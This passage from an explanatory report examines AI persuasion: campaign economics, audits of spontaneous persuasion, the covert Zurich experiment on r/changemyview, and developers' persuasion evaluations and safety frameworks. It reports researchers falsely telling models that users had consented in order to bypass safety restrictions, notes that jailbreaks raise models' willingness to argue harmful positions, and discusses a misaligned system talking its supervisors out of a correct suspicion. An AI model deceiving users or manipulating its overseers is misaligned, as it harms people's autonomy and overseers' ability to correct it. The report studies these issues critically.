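A campaign also couldn't be sure which prompt would make a model most persuasive. In a second experiment, in November 2025, GPT-5 raised agreement with its side by 20.4 points when the researchers simply told it to persuade, and by 11.0 when they gave it the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. The same prompt appeared to help Claude and Grok, but it made no clear difference across all the models, so the earlier result may not hold for every model.

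Besides cost, Chen and colleagues considered how many people each method could win over. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would win over about 5,500 people. The Meta advertisement that offered $1 reached 8,253 people, of whom fewer than 1% typed two statements. At that rate, showing it to 130 million adults would win over about 57,000. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and win over 21,000.

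The researchers conclude that advertising is much easier to scale, but this also depends on the discount. By these figures, the chatbot on Meta and the YouTube campaign win nearly the same share of the people they reach, 0.044% and 0.050%. If advertisements keep 14% of their effect, the YouTube campaign wins 294,000 people and the researchers are clearly right. They also suspect that a campaign would get fewer replies than they did, because people respond more readily to a university.

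### Campaign texts and covert accounts

A campaign doesn't have to attract people to a chatbot if it messages them first. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle. On some platforms, volunteers already hold two-way conversations with voters, and these measurably affect what the voters do. Campaigns and covert influence operations now reportedly use AI for such conversations too.

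That is evidence of use, but it doesn't include reply rates, which would determine whether texting is cheap. If a text costs 3 cents to send, 1% of people start a conversation, and running the model costs 5 cents per conversation, then each conversation costs $3.05 in total. At Chen's 5-point effect, that is $61 per persuaded voter. If 5% of people reply, the cost falls to $13. A better list of phone numbers would change the cost per persuaded voter much more than a better model would.

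Covert operations also have to get past the platforms. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks to become stricter as AI improves. Reddit hid most of the Zurich researchers' accounts, but the rest kept posting.

The 2024 elections were an early test of the more dramatic predictions. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that an automated call in New Hampshire, which used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting, reached up to 20,000 people. It also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. Simon and Altay reach a similar conclusion and give more weight to politicians' willingness to lie.

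This is good evidence against the predictions of catastrophe but much weaker evidence that AI had no effect. Nobody can rerun an election without AI, and a half-point shift could decide a close race yet be undetectable among everything else that moves voters. The best-known incidents of 2024 also involved fake audio and images, whereas the large effects in the experiments come from conversation, and voters in 2024 had few persuasive chatbots to talk to.

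### People who already talk to chatbots

Many people now go to chatbots on their own, although the attention argument assumes that somebody has to bring them there. According to OpenAI figures cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. They sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, and more than 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work.

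The same study found that political content appears regularly in AI conversations but makes up a minority of use, and that its share varies several-fold between platforms and between regions. Most political use is practical. People ask for an explanation, a summary, a translation, a draft or help in dealing with an institution, and less often express a political opinion.

The number of people who use generative AI for political news and information is probably rising. In a 2024 survey that Simon and Altay cite, only 7% of people used it for this purpose, and 27% trusted it to do so. Hendrix (2026) writes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people use chatbots to find or create election information.

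Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure has chosen the source and is already giving it their attention. Scarce attention is therefore a bigger obstacle for a campaign, which has to pay for every conversation, than for the company that runs a popular chatbot, which gets conversations as part of its business. Without the recruitment costs, Chen's calculation includes only the 5 cents for running the model, and the cost per persuaded voter falls to $1.

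Hackenburg and colleagues see this as one way in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Even if all sides in a contest can use the best systems, the companies that build them could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their models will argue for. They don't claim that any company has done this.

The $1 figure relies on an effect from a conversation that was entirely about politics. Kalla's eight-week experiment, in which the chatbot argued only when the subject came up, is much closer to what a company could do without driving its users away. The shift he found would be about 0.7 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. Access to people's daily conversations brings little influence if they rarely talk about the subject, and users would notice the attempt to persuade them if the chatbot kept raising it.

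That result is the best evidence on Simon's side, but it comes from one experiment. A 0.7-point shift across hundreds of millions of users would also amount to a large number of people. And because the models' effects fade over months, Hackenburg and colleagues think the consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. Regular use could renew the effect before it fades.

### Persuasive language that nobody asked for

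A model may influence people even when no one has told it to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in answers to ordinary requests for information or advice. They turned the ten most upvoted requests from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things, into one-sentence questions. They simulated conversations between an AI "user" and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The simulated user replied in one of 15 styles, such as arguing, venting or asking for facts. The researchers told the model to be persuasive in half of the conversations and gave it only minimal instructions in the rest.

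40 questions × 15 styles × 5 models × 2 instructions = 6,000 conversations

Another model call labelled each reply using a list of 40 persuasive techniques. Although the models were not instructed to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. The researchers also labelled 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the same Reddit posts, and 63.4% contained at least one.

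| Technique | Models' replies | Human comments |
|---|---|---|
| Any persuasive technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Appeal to logic | 68.9% | 22.6% |
| Framing, or presenting the matter in a particular light | 34.3% | 4.9% |

People relied more than the models did on negative emotions and on the experience of non-experts. The models' mix of techniques hardly changed with the user's style but did change with the subject. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall.

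The 99.96% figure reflects a broad definition of persuasion as well as the models' behaviour. Poungpeth and colleagues count logic, evidence and encouragement as persuasion, so almost any helpful answer qualifies. In one of their examples, a student says that depression is making it hard to finish assignments. The model answers that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode, adds a statistic about campus counselling and suggests asking what support the school offers. The researchers count the first statistic as social proof (the suggestion that many others are in the same position) and the second as evidence-based persuasion, though a doctor might say the same things to comfort a patient.

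The difference between models and people is more informative, because the same kind of list applied to both. But the models tended to write long replies, which may explain part of the difference, as with the Zurich comments. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the five models studied, and they are less reliable for some techniques than for others. When two people labelled a sample of 53 replies, their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was 0.85 with all the judgements pooled, but 0.60 when every technique counted equally.

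No people took part in the simulated conversations, so the audit could not measure whether the techniques have any effect on real users. It shows how these models tend to answer 40 questions, but not how often users get such answers, which depends on what they ask.

### From counting conversations to finding causes

With a representative sample of real conversations, researchers could estimate what share touch on politics, what people want from those conversations and how often a model takes a side. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* has evidence of this kind and reports differences between platforms, so findings from one company's logs may not apply elsewhere.

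Logs are much worse evidence of whether the conversations change anyone's mind. People who ask a chatbot about immigration differ from people who don't, and some of them ask because their views are already shifting. If regular users of a chatbot drifted left over a year, the chatbot might have moved them, people who were drifting left might have been more likely to use it, or age or education might explain both the drift and the use. A log also doesn't record what the user would have read instead, which could have been a more partisan website.

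Studying conversations around a sudden event comes closer to identifying causes. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* compares conversations just before and just after the Associated Press called an election, and the researchers found that the form of political use changed. Little else should change at that moment, so the news probably caused the shift. This shows that politics affected the conversations, but not that the conversations affected people's politics. The news reached people in many other ways at the same time, and any change in their opinions could come from those.

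Some experimental evidence supports an effect in that direction. Poungpeth and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that models can influence what users believe without instructions to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite work showing that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views. To measure how large such shifts are over months of normal use, researchers have to randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot. Kalla did so, but only for eight weeks. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run a far larger experiment by surveying a random group of consenting users before and after, but it would also learn how to influence the rest of its users.

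## Why AI ethics readers start from consent

For one week in January 2012, Facebook experimented on 689,003 users who had not agreed to take part. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group's news feeds and some of the negative posts from another's. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote.

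The article counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. A Cornell University review board had decided the experiment was outside its remit because Facebook had run it for its own purposes. After an outcry, the journal published a notice of concern about consent, and Swissinfo reports that Facebook later admitted it had handled the study the wrong way.

People were angry about an effect that none of them could have noticed. Readers from AI ethics often approach persuasion research in a similar way, asking whether people consented and how they were treated. The answers don't depend on how many minds the models changed. The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview was an obvious case for them.

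### The rules on consent and deception

*Beyond the Individual* (Zent, Yong and colleagues, 2025) traces modern rules on consent to the trials of German doctors after the Second World War. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 required voluntary consent and allowed no risk greater than the potential benefit. The World Medical Association refined these principles in the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. In the United States, the Tuskegee study, which ran from 1932 to 1972, withheld penicillin from African-American men with syphilis, who did not know what the researchers were doing. In 1974, Congress passed a law that established review boards for research on people and a national commission on research ethics.

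The *Belmont Report* (1979) set out three principles, and US rules on research with human subjects are still based on them. Respect for persons means letting people decide what happens to them, which is why researchers must obtain consent. Beneficence means weighing risks against benefits, and justice means distributing both fairly.

Under the Belmont Report, researchers may withhold information if the study can't work otherwise, if participants face no undisclosed risks that are more than minimal, and if there is an adequate plan for debriefing them where appropriate. Researchers must also distinguish studies that disclosure would ruin from studies that it would only make less convenient. Much of the dispute over the Zurich experiment is about which kind of study it was.

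The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki calls for community engagement as well as informed consent, according to the World Medical Association's *Revised Declaration of Helsinki adopted by the global medical community*. The declaration has long stated that the search for knowledge never takes precedence over participants' rights. But it is a medical code, and The Publication Plan's *Redefining research ethics for a fairer future* (2025) notes that it still doesn't cover behavioural studies. Critics of the Zurich team can therefore cite its principles, but can't say that the declaration applied to the team's study.

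The Association of Internet Researchers has written guidelines for studies like this one. They give researchers questions to ask at each stage of a project instead of fixed rules. According to the 2012 version, the duty to protect people grows with their vulnerability. Zent and colleagues object that researchers wrote such guidelines by consulting one another, not the communities they study. Members of an online recovery group, for example, understand "anonymity" very differently from computer scientists.

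Researchers need consent even when they expect no harm. *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article, gives the practical reasons that competent adults are generally the best judges of their own well-being and that asking them prevents suspicion that would make later research harder. It adds that concern for well-being can't be the only justification, because researchers could then skip consent whenever asking might upset someone. Angeliki Kerasidou, an Oxford bioethicist quoted by Ho, gives a more basic reason: consent underpins respect for persons and supports their autonomy.

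In Horizons, the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst listed what an ethics committee should check before it lets researchers go without consent.

| Hurst's condition | The Zurich study |
|---|---|
| The risk is no greater than in daily life | The university called the risks minimal; Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably disqualified the study |
| No other method can answer the question | Disputed |
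| The knowledge is worth the loss of consent | Disputed |
| Participants learn about the study as soon as possible and can withdraw their data | The moderators told the forum almost six weeks after the team had written to them |
| The community's authority agrees | The team did not ask the moderators, who say they would have refused |

Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, but she did not claim that she would have rejected the study. The moderators would have refused, so her conditions would have ended the project on that forum. She also admitted that she might not have foreseen the invented identities.

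### The objections to the Zurich study

The objection about consent is the most general. Retraction Watch reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" on Bluesky. She rejected the idea that deceiving people in an online community without their consent could count as low risk. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) argued that researchers could already study manipulation by language models without experimenting on people who had not agreed.

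Impersonation wrongs people who never interacted with the bots. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) lists the marginalised groups that the accounts misrepresented among those the researchers failed. A comment from a fictitious Black man who opposes Black Lives Matter gives readers false evidence about what Black men think. Invented stories of abuse also make readers less likely to believe real survivors on the forum.

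The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a less dramatic comment in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. In it, the account claimed to have a Hispanic wife and described how her parents and aunts felt about immigration. Willison found it abhorrent that a made-up anecdote could have influenced his opinions.

The moderators objected separately to the profiling, writing that the team had targeted people "in personal ways that they did not sign up for". Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argues in her theory of privacy as contextual integrity that information carries the expectations of the setting in which somebody shared it. Moving it to a setting with different expectations can therefore wrong that person, even if the information was already public. Somebody who mentions her child's school in one public forum and her church in another has not agreed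 to let a machine combine the two to guess her ethnicity and politics, then use the guess in an argument against her.

Reddit's lawyer, Ben Lee, said in a statement quoted by 404 Media that the experiment violated the company's user agreement, the forum's own rules, and "academic research and human rights norms". The researchers admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. Lee's claim about human rights is harder to assess, because he doesn't name a particular norm in the published statement. Reddit also has a commercial interest, because it licenses its users' conversations to OpenAI for training models, and those conversations are worth less if machines wrote them.

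Finally, the coalition argued that the experiment damages other research. After the Facebook study and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, technology companies cited fears of unethical research when they restricted outside researchers' access, while continuing to experiment on their own users. The coalition expected companies to use ethics failures as an excuse again. It also thought companies were probably running many more unethical experiments with even less oversight, but it offered no evidence for that.

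The moderators wanted the results kept out of journals because publishing them would give other researchers a reason to ignore a community's rules. That argument is sensible, but the draft's figures reached the press anyway, and because no journal reviewed the study, nobody outside the team has been able to check how it handled the deleted posts.

### The prompt that claimed users had consented

Critics have emphasized that one of the team's prompts falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne magazine Pursuit, reports that the researchers gave this statement to three models to bypass their safety restrictions. Jaidka and Ahmed write that at least some of the agents had instructions to disregard ethical implications "in their persuasive exchanges".

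In the text that 404 Media printed, the line about ignoring ethical and privacy concerns is part of the instructions for profiling users, not for arguing with them. *Can AI Change Your View?* describes profiling only for the personalization condition.

Willison also quotes a different prompt, for writing comments, from a document Raphael Wimmer found that contained the prompts the team planned to use. The comment-writing prompt prohibited "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to make up a persona and past experiences. This distinction makes little sense from the reader's side, because a comment about an invented assault presents it as a real event.

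The false statement that users had consented still counts against the researchers. It suggests that they expected a model to refuse to profile people without permission, and that they chose to mislead it instead of reconsidering the profiling. It could also have been a stock phrase that somebody added as a precaution. Either way, the users had not consented, so the objection to the profiling doesn't depend on what the researchers were thinking.

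### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum explain in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) why concealment matters so much to this tradition. They define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's decision-making by exploiting their vulnerabilities. People can discount an attempt to influence them, argue back or walk away only if they know about it. If it is hidden, they may later act on a decision they wrongly believe was entirely their own.

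Posters who got replies from the Zurich accounts knew that whoever replied wanted to change their view, and they could inspect the arguments. They didn't know that a machine had written the reply, that the writer's experiences were fictional, or that the reply might be based on a profile of them. The fictional experiences fit the definition best, because readers gave weight to testimony they would have ignored if they had known where it came from. An honest argument from an undisclosed machine is a less clear case, since its logic is the same whoever wrote it.

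The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is only sometimes hidden. A guilt trip, for example, can work on somebody who sees what is happening. If he is right, concealment isn't necessary for manipulation, but that gives no reason to think the Zurich study was free of manipulation.

Even if the models had never won a delta, the team would still have posted under false identities, used a model to guess people's ethnicity, and broken the forum's rules. The moderators objected to the method itself when they wrote that "even a properly designed study conducted in this way would be unethical". An ethics committee also has to decide before anyone knows the result, so a large effect can't justify the experiment afterwards.

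The argument has limits. On a strict reading of Susser and colleagues' definition, a bot that changed nothing would not have subverted anyone's decision, so it would only have attempted manipulation. Some of the other harms also vary in size, since ten fake survivors damage a forum's trust less than ten thousand do. But these harms depend on how many people read the comments and believed the stories, which a count of changed minds doesn't measure.

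### Asking a community for permission

Traditional research ethics protects individuals, but the Zurich case showed that a forum can be harmed too. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell, who co-wrote the coalition's statement, asked on Bluesky whether r/changemyview users would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could work without that trust. Logan MacGregor, a moderator, told Ho that he had valued the forum as "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas" and that the experiment had left him feeling violated.

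Zent and colleagues were studying this kind of harm before the Zurich experiment became public. They held nine workshops with members, organisers and researchers from four online communities, including Wikipedia and r/AskHistorians. Participants thought research harms a community when it interferes with the community's purpose and benefits it when it supports that purpose. The communities often relied on one or a few "guardians" to protect them.

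An earlier case shows how ordinary ethics review can miss problems of consent. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system, to see whether they would accept it. The university's review board did not treat the project as research on human subjects, but the volunteers felt they had been experimented on and stopped trusting the university.

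Hurst compares moderators to the head of a school, whom researchers ask before they approach the pupils. The comparison explains why the Zurich team should have asked the moderators of r/changemyview. But a moderator's permission isn't the same as consent from each member, and nobody elected the moderators to consent for the members. Moderators could also veto research that might embarrass them, such as a study of whether they remove posts unfairly.

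Zent and colleagues' framework would not have resolved the dispute either. They designed it for well-intentioned research that fits a community's values, and they exclude cases of fundamental conflict. This study required undisclosed bots, which conflicted with a core rule of the forum. Their four communities had also worked with researchers before and were willing to do so again, so a more hostile forum might have asked for much more. Community permission is best understood as a requirement in addition to individual consent, because it catches harms that individual consent misses.

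### The researchers' replies

The researchers told the moderators that the subject was so important to society that they had to study it "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Kerasidou accepts that high social value can justify deception, but it is hard to show that this experiment had enough of it. On reflection, Willison doubted that the experiment was a credible comparison between models and people, because the models could invent experiences.

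The moderators went too far in the other direction when they wrote that the research "demonstrates nothing new". The draft describes the first large field experiment on the subject, whereas earlier studies used paid participants who knew they were being observed. The experiment had some value, though a firmer comparison would have needed the moderators' help.

The public may not share the researchers' priorities either. In Straub's *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats*, a letter about experiments on social media, nearly 40% of users valued transparency most, more than chose any other factor, including the purpose of the research. Although that is less than half, it gives little reason to assume that people would excuse secrecy for a good cause.

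The team also argued that the risk was low. Ho reports the team's estimate that the 13 surviving accounts posted 10 to 15 comments a day in a forum that received about 7,000. That is roughly 0.2%, so the bots hardly changed the forum as a whole. But the percentage is a poor measure of the risk to the people who received the comments, some of whom were discussing sexual violence with an account that had made up a history of abuse.

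The team recorded the deltas and votes its comments received, but nobody measured distress or other harm to users. Fiesler cited the anger on the forum as evidence of harm, but users became angry when they found out about the experiment, which might suggest that it would have been kinder never to tell them. Consent rules guard against this reasoning, because if only hurt feelings counted, a researcher could avoid all blame by keeping the experiment secret.

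The researchers' argument about hostile actors is stronger. People who run covert campaigns don't ask for consent, so a study whose participants have consented may underestimate what such campaigns can achieve. That is a reason to study covert persuasion, but it doesn't settle what researchers may do to people in the process. Security testers, who face a similar problem, may try to break into a company's computers without warning the staff, but they get the company's permission first. The equivalent here would be for moderators to agree to a test, announce that one will happen sometime during the year, and let members opt out.

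Asking for consent could skew the results. Members who know that a test is coming may become more suspicious, and only some forums would agree, perhaps the ones whose members are hardest to fool. Researchers would then underestimate the danger to other forums. The alternative the moderators prefer, OpenAI's tests on a downloaded copy of the forum, has a bigger limitation because it measures only how persuasive outsiders find a reply, not whether the reply changed the mind of the person who wrote the post.

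The researchers' best argument for not asking consent is realism. It is partly right, since people who have signed a consent form may read more critically or try to please the researchers. But the team could have tested most of what it wanted to know without keeping the whole study secret from participants. The expert-persuader experiments and the romance-scam study both hid the AI's involvement from people who had agreed to take part. Researchers can also ask volunteers in advance whether they accept that the study may mislead them.

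The researchers also weakened the argument themselves by describing the forum inconsistently. To show that the experiment was ethical, they called the forum a place "where people ask for arguments against views they hold", but to show that it was realistic, they said that users were unaware that anyone was trying to persuade them. People who post on r/changemyview are among the few on the internet who expect persuasion. The experiment could observe people who didn't suspect a machine, which is valuable, but not people who didn't expect an argument.

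MacGregor thought the researchers were "well-meaning" and right about the challenges of AI, but wrong about how to run the study. This seems fair. The researchers' best arguments show that covert persuasion is worth studying and that asking for consent makes it harder to study. But the only reason these arguments offer for not asking the moderators is that the moderators would have refused.

### Who gains from claims of superhuman persuasion

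Many writers in AI ethics are also suspicious because alarming results can be good advertising. A chatbot that can change anybody's mind sounds dangerous to a regulator, but an advertiser or a political campaign might want to buy it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and turns them into warnings. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of AI catastrophe and promises of AI utopia both make the systems seem more powerful than they are.

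The standard precedent is Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that told clients it could use psychological profiles to influence voters. Many of its critics repeated the claim when the scandal broke in 2018. Two years later, Britain's Information Commissioner reported that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and commonly available technology. The firm did misuse people's data, but there was little evidence that it was unusually good at persuading voters.

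The Zurich draft made similar claims without any company's help. It said the models performed better than "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". For its claim about existential risk, it cited *Levels of AGI* (2024) by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, which classifies AI systems by how they compare with skilled adults. The personalized comments reached the 99.4th percentile, and the second-highest class starts at the 99th. But *Levels of AGI* rates narrow systems separately from general ones, and it associates existential risk with general systems that reach this level across a wide range of tasks. A program that is very good at winning deltas belongs in the same narrow class as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997.

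The expert-persuader experiments are evidence against part of this charge. Hackenburg's team works at universities and at the UK government's AI Security Institute and doesn't sell the models, yet it found them more persuasive than every group of human persuaders. Dismissing the models' advantage in typed conversation as marketing is no longer reasonable. An institute that studies AI risks has its own interest in finding them, which is a reason to look for weaknesses in the design, but the advantage survived most of the checks described earlier.

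The experiments give little support for the product a company would most want to sell and critics most fear, a model that knows each voter and finds the argument that will work on her. Personalization added almost nothing, the models seemed to persuade mainly by supplying many claims quickly, and most of the effect faded within months.

AI ethics readers will keep asking who ran a study and who benefits from it, because even a true result can serve as advertising. Anthropic's 2024 comparison is a mild example, since the company measured its own product but claimed only that its best model was about as persuasive as people. Outsiders could repeat that experiment with volunteers, but only the company that runs a chatbot can test claims about its regular users.

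## Why AI safety readers start from capability trends

AI safety readers worry mainly about how well models persuade and whether they are getting better at it, so their worry, unlike the arguments about consent, depends on the results. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X in October 2023 that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". Readers who share this expectation see each experiment as one measurement in a series and care most about the trend.

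### What more persuasive models could lead to

One concern is that persuasive models will concentrate influence in a few organisations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the campaigns, companies and governments that already spend the most on public opinion could also afford the best systems. In their experiments, models beat professionals as well as amateurs, so these organisations could use them to replace the people who now write to voters and donors, whereas weaker models would only have assisted those people. The companies that build the models would also gain influence, because they decide which positions a model will argue for.

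The same researchers say that cheap persuasion could also have the opposite effect, by letting a small charity compete with a rich one. Much depends on who has access, and access will probably be wide, because a small, freely available model can be about as persuasive as a leading one from the year before.

Wide access also creates a danger of deception on a scale that used to need a large staff. A crowd worker paid £12 an hour, the lowest rate in the expert-persuader experiments, costs £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents to run their chatbot for one conversation, roughly a seventieth as much. The objection from reach still applies to political campaigns, which have to pay to get people talking. It applies less to a romance scammer once a victim has replied, because most of the remaining cost is probably the weeks of chatting.

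The risks of concentrated influence and widespread fraud partly work against each other. If only a few organisations have highly persuasive models, they gain influence but ordinary fraudsters lack the tool. Letting anyone download such a model makes fraud easier but removes some of those organisations' advantage. Anyone who forecasts the worst of both needs to explain how they would happen together.

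The third concern is about misaligned systems, whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended. People supervise AI systems by reading what they write, questioning them and deciding whether to release them, so a misaligned system that argues well might talk its supervisors out of a correct suspicion. None of the persuasion experiments tests this, because the people being persuaded were members of the public who had no reason to look for faults in the model. The closest evidence is that the models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. It was 7.0 points among people a quarter of the way up the range of knowledge and 5.4 points among those three quarters of the way up. A supervisor who suspects the system may be much harder to persuade than either group.

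Persuasive models might also help supervisors. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Khan and colleagues tested a version of this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where judges answered questions about a text they had not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help, and judges did better when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. But this protection depends on an opposing debater, which is missing when a supervisor talks with a single system.

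### How developers test persuasiveness

OpenAI's best-known test uses r/changemyview without posting there. The company collected persuasive replies that members of the forum had written and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then rated each reply from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. The score is a probability:

score = probability that a random model reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply

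OpenAI reported this score as a percentile. GPT-3.5 scored about 38, o1-mini about 77, and o3-mini, released in January 2025, about 82. OpenAI treated a score above 95 as a sign of clearly superhuman performance.

The score rises more slowly as models improve. Suppose the ratings of human and model replies follow bell curves of the same width. Then

lead in standard deviations = √2 × z

where z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the given share of values falls. For a score of 82%, z is 0.92 and the lead is 1.3 standard deviations. For 95%, z is 1.64 and the lead is 2.3. A model that had gone from 82 to 95 would therefore have widened its lead over human replies by about 80%, although the score had risen by only 13.

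OpenAI's figure of 82 for o3-mini isn't directly comparable to the 99.4th percentile that the Zurich draft reported for its personalized comments a few months later. OpenAI compared single replies, while the Zurich team ranked its average success rate among the average success rates of individual users. Similarly, a tennis player who beats a random club member in 82% of matches could easily have a better season's record than 99% of the club.

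OpenAI has also tested how its models affect attitudes. For GPT-4o's system card, an August 2024 document describing the model's tests and risks, it compared the model's articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI also tested GPT-4o's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races. Spoken conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person, and a week later the effect on opinions was below one percentage point.

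Some tests involve no people. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist who tries to get money from another model playing the victim. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of its conversations, well ahead of OpenAI's earlier models, though it did so partly by asking for small sums. Such tests are cheap to run and can be repeated exactly with every new model, but a model may be a poor substitute for a human victim. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model they tested used more manipulative cues with simulated participants than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently in conversation.

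Other tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people of something harmful, regardless of whether it would succeed. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), Kowal, Timm and colleagues had one model play the persuader and another the persuadee, and used a third to judge whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Many leading models were willing to argue for harmful positions when instructed to, and attacks that disable a model's safeguards made them more willing. Because the persuadee is not a real person, researchers can test topics that they could not ethically try on volunteers.

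Akbulut's team at Google DeepMind measured attempted manipulation in conversations with real people. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. When they also told it to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one of eight kinds, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. When they instead told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation, 8.8% of its replies still contained one. Another model labelled the replies, after the team had checked its judgments on 499 replies against those of human annotators. An appeal to fear can be fair when the danger is real, so 8.8% is better read as the rate of suspect language than of successful manipulation.

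A developer can train a model to refuse, and in Costello's fourth study GPT-5.2 mostly refused. Refusal gives no protection once somebody removes the safeguards, so safety readers also want to know how persuasive a model could be if it didn't refuse.

### OpenAI's persuasion category and its removal

In December 2023 OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, a plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rated each from "low" to "critical".

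On persuasion, "medium" meant content about as persuasive as typical human writing, or more so. A "high" model would be nearly as persuasive as people who can change a whole country's mind, such as politicians who win campaigns. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place.

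Persuasion was the only category in which GPT-4o rated above low. OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 also rated medium.

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the beta version of its framework with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company presented the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The system card for its o3 model, released a day later, followed the new list. The change ended the main public series of persuasion scores, including the one based on r/changemyview.

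OpenAI explained the decision in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The company says that many problems of AI persuasion need society-wide solutions, and mentions its work on standards for tracing the origin of digital media and on state laws in Florida and California. It also says that persuasion doesn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A tracked risk must also be plausible, measurable and new, and its harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

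Persuasion is clearly measurable, but the last condition is harder to meet. The effects in the expert-persuader experiments had mostly faded after five to ten months, and opponents can argue back in the meantime. On current evidence, OpenAI has a reasonable case that persuasion is a slow and partly reversible harm. But people may act before the effect fades. An election result stands even if voters later change their minds back, and a scam victim who realizes the mistake has still lost the money.

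Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, was unconvinced by OpenAI's reasoning. He agrees that the company left persuasion out because it sees the danger as "mundane and reversible", but he doesn't expect the danger to stay that way. He links the decision to another deletion. The beta version called for monitoring "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody had yet identified, whereas under the new version OpenAI adds a risk after it becomes known. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

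Mowshowitz's objection is stronger if persuasiveness is rising quickly. If a company stops tracking a capability that later becomes dangerous, it won't have the earlier measurements that would have shown the change coming. Tracking a capability that stays harmless wastes little beyond the testing effort. OpenAI could have kept publishing the scores without treating persuasion as a reason to hold back a release.

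The removal also spared OpenAI an awkward judgment about whether a model had reached the old "high" rating, which would have blocked its release. Some models out-persuade professional canvassers and world-champion debaters in typed conversation, which arguably moves them towards that rating. It is unclear whether they have reached it, because no experiment has compared them with a successful politician or a whole campaign team. There is no sign that OpenAI expected this progress. The scores it had published by early 2025 had levelled off, with GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all between about 80 and 90.

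### Google DeepMind's threshold

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite approach by introducing a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Critical Capability Levels are points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

The current wording is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts that the company has identified, and if this would reasonably lead to harm on a severe scale beyond what would happen without generative AI. Unlike OpenAI's old scale, which rated a model by the people it could match, this test doesn't compare models with people. A model that persuades no better than an average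 canvasser could still reach the level if it interacted with enough people.

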